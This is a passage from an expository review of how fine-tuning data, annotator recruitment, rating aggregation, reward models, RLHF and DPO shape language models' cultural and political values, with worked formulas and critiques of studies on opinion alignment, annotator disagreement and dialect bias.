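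As Ryan and colleagues acknowledge, comparing released models cannot isolate the effect of a single decision. Later work has tried more controlled changes. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) reports that models differing only in their supervised fine-tuning data ranked significantly differently on the Slovene LLM Arena, a Slovene-language leaderboard. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) replaced 2,000 English items in a 24,000-item fine-tuning set with Tamil ones. Scores on the tasks that the Tamil items covered rose from 71.6% to 79.5%. Similar swaps added at most 2.3 points in languages the models already handled fairly well, such as Vietnamese and Malay, and one recent model, Gemma 4, did not change measurably in any language.

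In the same study, adding English examples of a retrieval task lowered the Tamil retrieval score from 93.7% to 67.0%, while the English score stayed within 3 points. A developer who tested only in English would have missed this drop. The study tested specific tasks, such as identifying a topic or an intent, so the effects may differ in size in open conversation.

Outsiders can run more such tests when developers release their materials. *Tulu 3* (2024) published its SFT mixture and, for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, a version from every training stage. Other developers at least report the composition of their data. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) states that 64.0% of the final SFT set for its Evon model was in English, up from 50.7% in the first stage. Without these figures, a buyer in India might not have guessed that a model billed as "Indic-first" learnt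 mostly from English examples at this stage. The paper also reports that the team discarded one training run because of an error in splitting the data.

### Survey answers from seven countries

To study opinions, Ryan and colleagues used GlobalOpinionsQA, a collection of 2,556 questions from international surveys. They picked the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia to represent different regions, and kept the 245 questions that people in all seven countries had answered. One question is whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. In Jordan 86% of respondents called it unacceptable, compared with 69% in Nigeria and 16% in the United States.

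The researchers compared the probability that each model gave to every answer option with the share of people in a country who had chosen it. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence measures how far each of the two distributions lies from their average, so it is zero when the model's probabilities match the country's answers exactly. They then subtracted the model's similarity to each other country from its similarity to the United States. A positive result means the model is closer to American opinion than to that country's.

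Llama 2 was 0.3 percentage points closer to American opinion than to Jordanian opinion, and Llama 2 Chat was 4.5 points closer. The same gap for China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, but Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Every aligned model in the main comparison showed the same reversal for Nigeria. The differences for Germany and Australia barely changed. Yi and Qwen, which were aligned in China, either moved the same way or barely moved, so the developer's nationality does not seem to explain the shift.

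These shifts are small, and because the measure is a difference between two similarities, a shift could mean that a model moved towards American opinion, away from Jordanian opinion, or both. The test also made the models choose an option, whereas a chat model asked about alcohol might describe several views. It is also not obvious what the right result would be, since a model that matched Jordanian opinion perfectly would call drinking unacceptable most of the time, which many users elsewhere would not want. Ryan and colleagues say that the questions have no correct answers and that developers should not train on them.

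The cause is also uncertain. The Llama figures cover SFT and preference tuning together. The best evidence that SFT data can shift opinions comes from controlled training in *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025), where the same base models expressed different stances on immigration after SFT on different datasets. However, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) found a strong correlation between the political stances in training data and those of the models, and this correlation was already present in most base models. SFT may therefore strengthen or weaken a leaning that the model already has.

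The direction of the change also varies between developers. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their aligned versions in situations where a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference. Alignment made Llama much more likely to allow the personal preference and Qwen slightly more so, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norm. A family advice service that switched between these models could therefore start giving users different advice about when to defer to custom, even if it kept its instructions the same.

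## Who rates the answers, and by what instructions

What a model learns from preference data depends on who judged the answers and what instructions they had. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), one of the oldest and fullest public accounts, describes how OpenAI hired, tested and instructed the annotators for InstructGPT. Developers have since published much less about this process.

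### Forty contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test with four parts:

- They marked which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and OpenAI compared their marks with its researchers' own.
- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI again measured their agreement with the researchers.
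- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average grade of 6 on the third, but it treated these as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively. It wanted a team that could recognise offence to many groups. Since it could not legally hire on demographic criteria, it relied on the fourth part, in which candidates assessed this ability themselves.

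Half of this test scores candidates on their agreement with OpenAI's researchers, so a candidate in Manila who found different things offensive, for good local reasons, would have been less likely to get the job.

OpenAI also sent its annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey. Only 19 people, about half of the team, responded. Of the respondents, 53% (ten people) gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian and 17% gave their nationality as American. Three-quarters were under 35, according to Chalkidis, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. An earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), surveyed 21 of its annotators, who were more likely to be White and American. The make-up of a team can evidently change a lot between projects, so a developer would have to report it for each model.

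### Instructions, prompts and rankings

The researchers wrote the annotators' instructions, revised them during the project and answered questions in a shared chat room. While collecting training data, they told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final tests, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A reader who saw only the test instructions would therefore get the wrong idea of which priorities had guided the model's training.

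Those test instructions also included a reminder that users live in different countries, so annotators should not assume, for example, that "football" means American football or that "the president" is the American one. An annotator following this advice might mark down an explanation of the Moon landing that assumed the child reading it was American. The published extract does not show whether the training instructions contained the same advice.

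Most of the prompts came from customers who tried early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. OpenAI removed personal information and accepted at most about 200 prompts from each customer. Customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, and annotators wrote the rest. Nearly half of the customers' prompts were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement.

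A language-identification program classified about 96% of the dataset as English, and OpenAI thought the true share might be 99% or more. The annotators therefore mainly judged English answers to requests from the company's early customers, and hiring in more countries would not have changed that. The annotators also had to infer what each customer wanted, and OpenAI acknowledged that they could be wrong.

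For each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. Annotators also graded the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7 and recorded specific faults, such as denigrating a protected group. The reward model learnt only from the comparisons.

Annotators still usually rate answers by comparing them, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many developers let annotators express how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which did not allow ties. But developers often keep only which answer won, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

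To check quality, OpenAI measured how often its annotators agreed with one another and found that they did so 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired through the same suppliers but not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. In the earlier summarising project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The first group disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons even though its members had been chosen for their agreement with the same researchers, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

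According to Lambert, developers now buy such data by first agreeing on detailed instructions with a data company. The data then arrives in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. The developer uses the first weeks to work out what it wants, and it usually discards more of the early data than of later batches. The instructions in the contract may therefore differ from those used to produce the data that the model is finally trained on.

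The default terms of contracts for human preference data often forbid the buyer to publish it. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data along with the methods for collecting it. Outsiders don't know how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from people.

### Three roles for an annotator

Suppose an annotator compares two answers about polygamy, one that describes the practice and one that condemns it. Why should the developer care which one the annotator prefers? Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference tuning through a reward model.)

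Under *extension*, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. Annotators should pick the answer the company would pick, and the company can overrule any choice it dislikes.

Under *evidence*, an annotator's judgment gives the designers reason to believe something they might not have known. The judgment may concern a fact, such as whether the answer describes Senegalese law correctly, or a community's views, such as whether Senegalese readers would find the answer offensive.

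Under *authority*, the annotators' judgment counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. They can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer, provided that they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to give them this power.

Coyne works out what each role implies for recruiting raters and combining their judgments, but does not list what a developer should disclose. The last column of the table lists the disclosures that follow from each role.

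| Role | Whom to recruit | How to combine judgments | What outsiders need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Usually one verdict, with disagreement treated as noise | The designers' instructions and how closely annotators had to agree with them |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually one verdict | The annotators' expertise and how the developer checked it |
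| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Keep the share of people on each side | Which community, how the developer sampled it, and how opinion divided |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point | Whom the group represents, how the developer chose it, and when the company may overrule it |

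Coyne classes InstructGPT as "extension" because OpenAI said it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences and selected annotators accordingly. If that was the aim, any objection should be to the aim itself, not to the annotators' failure to represent the world's users. Anthropic's 2022 work is closer to "evidence" because Anthropic mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.

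In practice, projects tend to mix these roles, which sometimes conflict. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they could recognise. That makes sense if annotators supply evidence, but the company's agreement tests could exclude the people whose evidence would have been new. OpenAI also asked annotators to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless without making clear whether to apply the company's standard, their community's or their own. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains the low agreement often found among annotators.

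Coyne considers the worst case to be a developer that presents its annotators as independent while keeping control of their verdicts. The developer then appears to share responsibility for harmful answers, though it has kept most of it. Disclosure would be a safeguard in this case, because anyone who could read the selection criteria and the rules for overruling annotators could check whether the annotators were independent.

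Authority is the hardest role to accept for annotators, because the company pays them, writes their questions and can dismiss them, so they may not seem independent. Coyne replies that organisations can hand decisions to bodies they have created, as governments do with independent agencies. This shows that annotators could have such authority, but a developer would still have to bind itself to their decisions. Coyne's two examples of this role come from research on methods. One lets the builder of a toxicity classifier choose which groups' judgments count and in what proportion.

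Coyne would have developers collect judgments separately for different questions instead of picking one role for everything. The company could decide whether its model sounds excited or neutral. Knowledgeable people would check statements about medication doses, and a sample of the community would judge offensiveness. A representative body would decide whether the model should take a stance on a political controversy. By the same reasoning, such a body might decide how far the model should go in judging polygamy. Coyne concedes that this would cost more and that somebody would still have to weigh the results against each other.

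### Ratings from 1,095 people

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model changes depending on who rates the answers and how those ratings are treated. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person read five prompts with one answer each and rated every answer, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", for five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, helpfulness, and stereotypical bias. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, with about three people rating each pair.

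All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A model without safety training wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to respond as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. The researchers removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving suspiciously uniform ratings.

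On average across the five qualities, people disagreed on 85.3% of the pairs. This counts any difference, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree", so it is not the share of answers on which people took opposite sides.

Some disagreement was linked to participants' gender, race and politics. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated answers 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages are differences in odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of rating an answer as toxic, a man would have a chance of about 45%.

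Seven of the 70 such comparisons in the analysis were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce three or four at the usual threshold, but most of the seven had p-values well below it. The participants' country made no significant difference to any of the five qualities, though this may not generalize to countries that differ more than Germany and the United States do.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. Each comparison used the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored their outputs for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on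 conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'.

These effects are small but consistent across the models, which is decent evidence that the choice of annotators affects the trained models but poor evidence that one group gives better feedback. If GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness is closer to the White participants' than to the Black participants', models trained on the Black participants' ratings will score lower for that reason alone.

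### Whether to keep the disagreement

Ali and colleagues found larger effects when they varied how they processed the toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each method lowered the average toxicity score compared with the same models before fine-tuning. The last column follows from the size of the dataset.

| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity | Ratings available |
|---|---|---|
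| Keep every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings of each pair | 0.229 | 1,761 |
| Take the majority vote on each pair | 0.158 | 1,761 |
| Keep only the first person's rating | 0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 0.039 | About 260 |
| Keep every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 | 5,475 |
| Keep every rating, two-point scale | 0.198 | Fewer than 5,475 |

Toxicity fell about 53% more with every rating kept than with majority voting, and about 22% more with the five-point scale than with the two-point scale. The researchers conclude that disagreement among raters is a valuable signal and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

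However, the amount of data differed between conditions. Keeping every rating leaves three times as many as majority voting does, and the paper does not report how many training examples each method produced. The poor result for unanimous pairs may be due only to how few there were.

Averaging is a fairer comparison, because it also leaves one rating per pair. It did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it also hides disagreement. If one person strongly agrees that an answer is toxic and another strongly disagrees, the average is neutral. So learning that people disagree is probably not why the models improved. A likelier explanation is that majority voting works badly with three people and five options, because votes often tie. The researchers broke ties at random, and the result was barely better than using one person's rating. The experiment gives developers a good reason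 not to throw ratings away, but much weaker evidence that models benefit from disagreement itself.

The comparison of scales has a similar problem. The researchers created the two-point version by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones, so it had both coarser and fewer ratings. People given only two options might also have answered differently.

Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 answers and agreed with them 85% of the time on average, which seems adequate for the larger differences in toxicity. The results are harder to generalise, because the seven models were all "uncensored" versions with plenty of toxicity to remove, and the training data was entirely about gender. There is less room to improve a commercial model that is rarely toxic, and the study does not show whether the same methods would help with medical advice or a child's question about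 the Moon. The researchers also did not test whether the less toxic models had become less helpful.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a study of hate speech by Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), gives less reason to expect that the problem can be fixed after the ratings are collected. It used about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. In 42.6% of the test-set posts on which annotators disagreed, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. When two annotators chose different labels for one of these posts, the words they had highlighted as the basis for their decisions overlapped substantially in 73% of cases. They seem to have noticed the same things but drawn the line between hateful and offensive in different places.

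Muhumuza and colleagues trained three small classifiers: one on majority votes, one on the shares of votes, and one that modelled 106 annotators individually and averaged their predictions. Each was right about 80% of the time on posts where the annotators had agreed. On disputed posts, accuracy fell to 58% for the first two and 55% for the third. The classifier trained on majority votes was the most confident when it misclassified posts on the border between hateful and offensive.

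This result need not conflict with the results on toxicity, because the two studies measured different things. Accuracy requires one correct label for each post, and people dispute which label is correct for these posts. A classifier that reproduced the split perfectly would get no credit for it. Muhumuza and colleagues also treat the extension of their results to preference tuning as a hypothesis. They propose replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a graded scale of harm, which is consistent with the advantage of the five-point scale in the toxicity study.

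Preference data for general assistants contains plenty of disagreement too. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis which found that annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples in two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and which attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. Xu and colleagues want developers to publish each annotator's judgments, as the makers of HelpSteer2 did in an update after first releasing only averages. Others could then combine the judgments in different ways and see what each method hides.

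### Preferences that nobody could express

Recruiting a wider range of annotators will not help much if the answers they rate are all alike. An annotator who wants religious guidance on polygamy, for example, might be given four neutral surveys of opinion. The annotator must still rank them, and the data will record a preference for, say, the shortest.

Several projects have recruited annotators beyond the usual pool of contractors. Coyne cites PRISM, a 2024 dataset of individual feedback from people of different cultures, as one of the few efforts to make annotators more diverse or representative. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a larger dataset, Community Alignment. According to Ali and colleagues' summary, the paper found that 15,000 people in five countries varied significantly more in their preferences than 21 leading language models did.

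The Community Alignment paper argues that existing ways of collecting preferences cannot teach a model some of the things people want, and it presents a dataset designed to fill this gap. It does not claim that a model should adopt every preference it can learn. Being able to represent varied preferences is a step towards deciding which to serve. A developer that advertises a diverse group of annotators should therefore also disclose which models wrote the answers and how much those answers differed.

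### Do annotators' backgrounds matter?

A sceptic could still doubt that demographic tables are worth publishing, because people's backgrounds predict their individual judgments badly. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for that premise. In three datasets of judgments about offensive text, no single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of the variation. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

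Wang and colleagues nevertheless found a use for the annotators' demographic profiles. They asked language models to predict the judgments with and without the profiles. The profiles hardly improved predictions of individual annotators' judgments. But when models with no special training for the task predicted the average judgment of everyone who had rated a text, the profiles reduced their squared error from 0.191 to as little as 0.128.

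Their explanation divides a judgment into three parts: how people in general see the text, how a person's background shifts that view, and a remainder specific to the individual. If the remainders are independent and have variance σ², their average across n people has variance σ²/n. In a large group, the remainders therefore cancel out, but a shift shared by its members does not. Averaging makes the effect of background easier to see but does not make it larger.

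This answers the objection for large groups. A developer reports demographics because a shared leaning in the group could carry over to the model, not so that readers can guess how one annotator voted. For small groups the sceptic has a point. If half of a population would call an answer offensive, the proportion who say so in random panels of 40 people would typically vary by about 8 percentage points, which is more than the gap of about 5 points between men and women in the earlier example. In panels of 1,000 it would vary by less than 2 points. The ratings from a team of 40 may therefore depend as much on which individuals happened to be in it as on their nationalities.

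The 6.2% figure covers one characteristic at a time, and several together might explain more. It also concerns only offensiveness. Background might matter more when annotators judge, for example, whether an answer in Nigerian English sounds natural.

Demographic figures are most useful when reported with the number of annotators, the share who answered the survey and the population they should represent. Xu and colleagues recommend following survey research by defining that population first, setting quotas for its groups and giving more weight to any that end up underrepresented. For annotators whose job is to copy the designers' judgment, the selection rules matter more than the demographics. OpenAI's 75% agreement target is probably a better guide to InstructGPT's behaviour than the fact that ten of its annotators identified as Southeast Asian.

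## How ratings become a reward and change the model

Annotators' ratings reach the developer as a list of choices between answers. To train a model on these choices, the developer has to turn them into numbers, usually with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that every answer has a score, called a *reward*, and that the difference between two rewards determines how often people pick one answer over the other:

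P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, r(x, A) is the reward of answer A, and d is the reward of A minus the reward of B. P(A over B) is the probability that an annotator picks A, and exp is the exponential function. When d is zero the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as d grows. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change it.

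A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output r instead of text. Training adjusts its weights to minimise the average of −ln P over all recorded choices, where ln is the natural logarithm and P is the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice.

Suppose the prompt asks whether it is wrong for a man to have two wives. Answer A describes polygamy and leaves the judgment to the user, while answer B condemns it. If 70% of annotators prefer A, the average loss is −0.7 ln P − 0.3 ln(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A. The loss is lowest when P is 0.7, so the fitted reward for A exceeds that for B by d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the annotators split evenly, d is zero.

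Now suppose the developer takes a majority vote first and records only the winner. Every label favours A, so the average becomes −ln P, which keeps falling as d grows. A d of 3 corresponds to 95% agreement and a d of 5 to 99.3%, but no finite value is best. The only limit on d comes from *regularisation*, which is any technique that discourages extreme values, such as stopping training early.

Who the annotators are matters just as much. Suppose 80% of annotators in one country prefer A, but only 40% do in another. The table shows how d changes with the mix of annotators from the two countries.

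| Annotators from the first country | Annotators who prefer A | d if the developer keeps every vote | d after one majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 0.85 | No limit, in favour of A |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | No limit, in favour of A |
| 25% | 50% | 0 | Depends on how the developer breaks ties |
| None | 40% | −0.41 | No limit, in favour of B |

If the developer hired raters only in the second country, the sign of the reward would reverse, even with the same prompt, answers and instructions. Taking the majority vote of a small panel has a milder version of the effect in the last column. If 70% of a population prefers A, a majority of a random panel of three will favour A about 78% of the time, which raises d from 0.85 to 1.29.

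With three or more answers, the choice of which answers to compare can also change which one gets the highest reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when annotators differ in ways the data does not record, the fitted rewards rank answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Suppose the developer adds answer C, which condemns polygamy more harshly than B. Of the annotators, 60% rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A scores 60%, because 60% of annotators prefer it to B and the same 60% prefer it to C. B scores 70%, because 40% prefer it to A and all of them prefer it to C. B therefore gets the highest reward even though most annotators prefer A to B. If the developer had left out C, A would have gotten the highest reward.

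*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cautions that Borda count describes an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a perfectly flexible reward model. Real reward models learn from a sparse sample and must generalise from one prompt to another, so the voting rule is harder to see in practice.

### From scores to a changed model

The developer then trains the language model to give answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started from. The training maximises

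average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this objective, π is the model being trained and y is its answer to prompt x. The starting model, usually the version after SFT, is π_ref. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the answers that π generates, where π(y | x) is the probability that π gives answer y to prompt x. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The developer chooses β, the weight of the KL penalty. According to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), the penalty is used in the hope of keeping the model from overfitting to a reward model that may be inaccurate.

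This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best possible model, π*, multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Training only approximates this solution. The odds of answer A against answer B in the tuned model are the odds in the starting model times exp(d/β).

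The next table applies this to the 70% preference, with d = 0.85. It shows A's share of the tuned model's answers, counting only those that are A or B.

| Penalty weight β | Starting model gave A 50% of the time | Starting model gave A 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

When the penalty is strong, the same ratings produce very different models depending on the starting point, while a weak penalty makes the view of the 30% who preferred B almost disappear from the answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the extreme case in which there is no penalty and the best model always gives the top-scoring answer. The paper calls this preference collapse, and it can happen even if the reward model has recorded the 70/30 split perfectly. The paper also cites work showing that preference collapse disproportionately affects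 groups underrepresented in the preference data.

When annotators split evenly, d is zero and the tuned model keeps the starting model's odds, whatever β is. The earlier stages of training therefore determine the answers to the most evenly disputed questions. A deployer who knew everything about the annotators but neither β nor the starting model could not work out how the model would answer. The formulas also do not improve the ratings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that converting choices cleanly into model updates does not make the choices complete or representative.

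### Tuning without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of the same name, DPO, which skips the reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which starts by rearranging the exact solution to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Replacing π* with π, the model in training, gives

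d = β ln[π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β ln[π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)]

The developer puts this d into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the annotators' choices. In effect, the reward comes from comparing the model's own probabilities with those of the starting model.

The share of annotators who prefer each answer therefore has the same effect as before. If β is 1, the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and 70% of annotators prefer A, then the best-fitting model gives A 70% of the time. If a majority vote has turned every label into A, the fit keeps improving as the probability of B shrinks towards zero.

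DPO makes outside scrutiny harder in one respect, because there is no separate reward model to examine. Outsiders can still calculate d, but only if they have both the model from before preference tuning and the finished one. Even where reward models exist, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, developers had historically neither released them openly nor evaluated them rigorously, which hid the step where values enter the system. Researchers have since tested dozens of open reward models, but the results may not apply to the private ones behind commercial products.

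### A reward model's ranking of countries

Ryan and colleagues tested whether the Starling reward model also favoured English-speaking Western countries in answers about topics other than where the speaker comes from. They collected 554 questions about countries from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag. ChatGPT wrote a template answer to each question, and the researchers filled in the names of 181 countries. They ranked the countries by reward for each question, reversed the order for unflattering questions (such as which country people never want to visit) and averaged the ranks.

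They then compared the result with two Gallup polls in which about 1,000 American adults had rated around 20 countries. The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation, was 0.926 with the 2017 poll and 0.849 with the 2023 poll. Among the countries in the polls, Britain, Canada and Japan ranked highest and North Korea ranked last. Among all 181 countries, the United States ranked second, behind Morocco.

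Ryan and colleagues conclude that Western preferences have a significant influence. The reward model's ranking correlates highly with American opinion, but they didn't compare it with opinion elsewhere, and a poll in Germany or Japan might have produced much the same ranking. GPT-4, rather than American annotators, judged the answers in the preference data. The reward model's ranking could have come from those judgments or from the language model that the developers turned into the reward model.

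Ryan and colleagues also ranked the countries by the probability each language model assigned to the same statements. The Starling chat model's ranking had little in common with the reward model's, even though Starling had been tuned with that reward model. Starling's ranking stayed close to those of its base model, Mistral, and the other models built on Mistral. The models built on Llama 2 also had rankings similar to one another.

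Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference tuning did not include questions like these, so the reward did not affect the answers. That fits the objective, which averages over the training prompts and so does not directly change the model's answers to other questions. However, the probability of a fixed sentence is only a rough guide to how a chat model answers a question, so the test could have missed some changes. Still, anyone who had examined only the reward model would have expected a bias that this test did not find in the tuned model. To predict the effect of a reward model, an auditor also needs to know which prompts the developer used with it.

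### Dialects in reward models

Everyone writes to a model in some variety of a language. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open reward models on African American English. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and used published rules to translate the texts from mainstream American English into African American English. A reward model is accurate if it gives the better answer the higher score.

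All 17 reward models were less accurate on the texts translated into African American English, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, the prompt asked where to have a sick dog put down. A reward model scored an answer that offered sympathy and suggested a vet above a refusal to help when both were in mainstream English, but scored the refusal higher when both were in African American English.

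The reward models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American English. Tuning a language model with such scores would steer its conversations away from the user's dialect. Whether that is a fault depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable and trustworthy than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is easier to call a fault, since few people would want worse answers because of the dialect they write in.

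It is uncertain how far these results apply to real speakers, because the rules produce some odd text. One translated answer tells the user to "uploat" blood test results. In an earlier check, African American English speakers rated texts produced with some of the same rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models may have penalised strange spelling as much as dialect. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six reward models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American English significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. This comparison is also inconclusive, because the texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models are not built to judge.

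Yang found an equally unstable pattern in ten reward models. Each model scored correct answers to reasoning problems twice, once with the problems in standard English and once in African American English. A positive number in the table means the average score was higher when the problems were in standard English.

| Task | Average difference in reward |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
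| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The direction of the differences thus changes with the task, and they are small compared with ordinary variation in scores. When Yang presented single words and word fragments without context, those found only in dialect texts received higher scores than those found only in standard texts. A developer who checked a reward model's vocabulary for dialect bias could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who checked whole answers.

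Yang's result for whole problems is weaker evidence about tuning than it may seem, because it compares two prompts with the same answer, while preference tuning compares answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gave every answer to an African American English prompt half a point less, the deduction would cancel out when those answers were compared, and the tuned model would be the same. The tests by Mire and colleagues, which include rival answers to one prompt, are closer to training. Neither Yang nor Mire and colleagues trained a language model on these rewards, so the effect on users remains an inference.

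### Which stage fixes a model's values

In the formula, the tuned model depends on both the starting model and the reward, and researchers disagree about which matters more for a model's values. Bhatia and colleagues argue that SFT largely determines those values. They took models that had already gone through SFT and tuned them on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as abortion and immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each response as supporting, neutral or opposing.

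They report that preference tuning changed these stances minimally or not at all, which understates some of their own figures. In the published results for UltraFeedback on three topics, the probability of a supportive response on climate change rose by 0.27 with one method, and the probability of a neutral response fell in every case, by 0.05 to 0.24. One of the largest shifts they report for SFT is 0.38. Preference tuning changed stances less than SFT did, but a user who wanted neutral answers might notice the difference.

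Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a low *value gap*, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take the same position. The answers differ in length, tone or style, so the choices between them contain almost no information about values.

To test this explanation, they had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They then tuned models with the supportive answers marked as preferred, and separately with the opposing answers marked as preferred. The table shows how much the probability of supporting immigration changed in a small Llama 3 model. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common algorithm for tuning with a reward model, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that leaves out the starting model.

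| Method | Ordinary data (UltraFeedback) | Contrasting answers, supportive one preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

Only DPO shows a clear effect of contrast. When the preferred answers opposed the stance that SFT had made likely, DPO moved the model only part of the way, as in the right-hand column of the earlier table on β. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A smaller β did let PPO move it further. In theory, PPO and DPO have the same best solution for the same data and β, so the difference between them must come from the settings or from how training works in practice.

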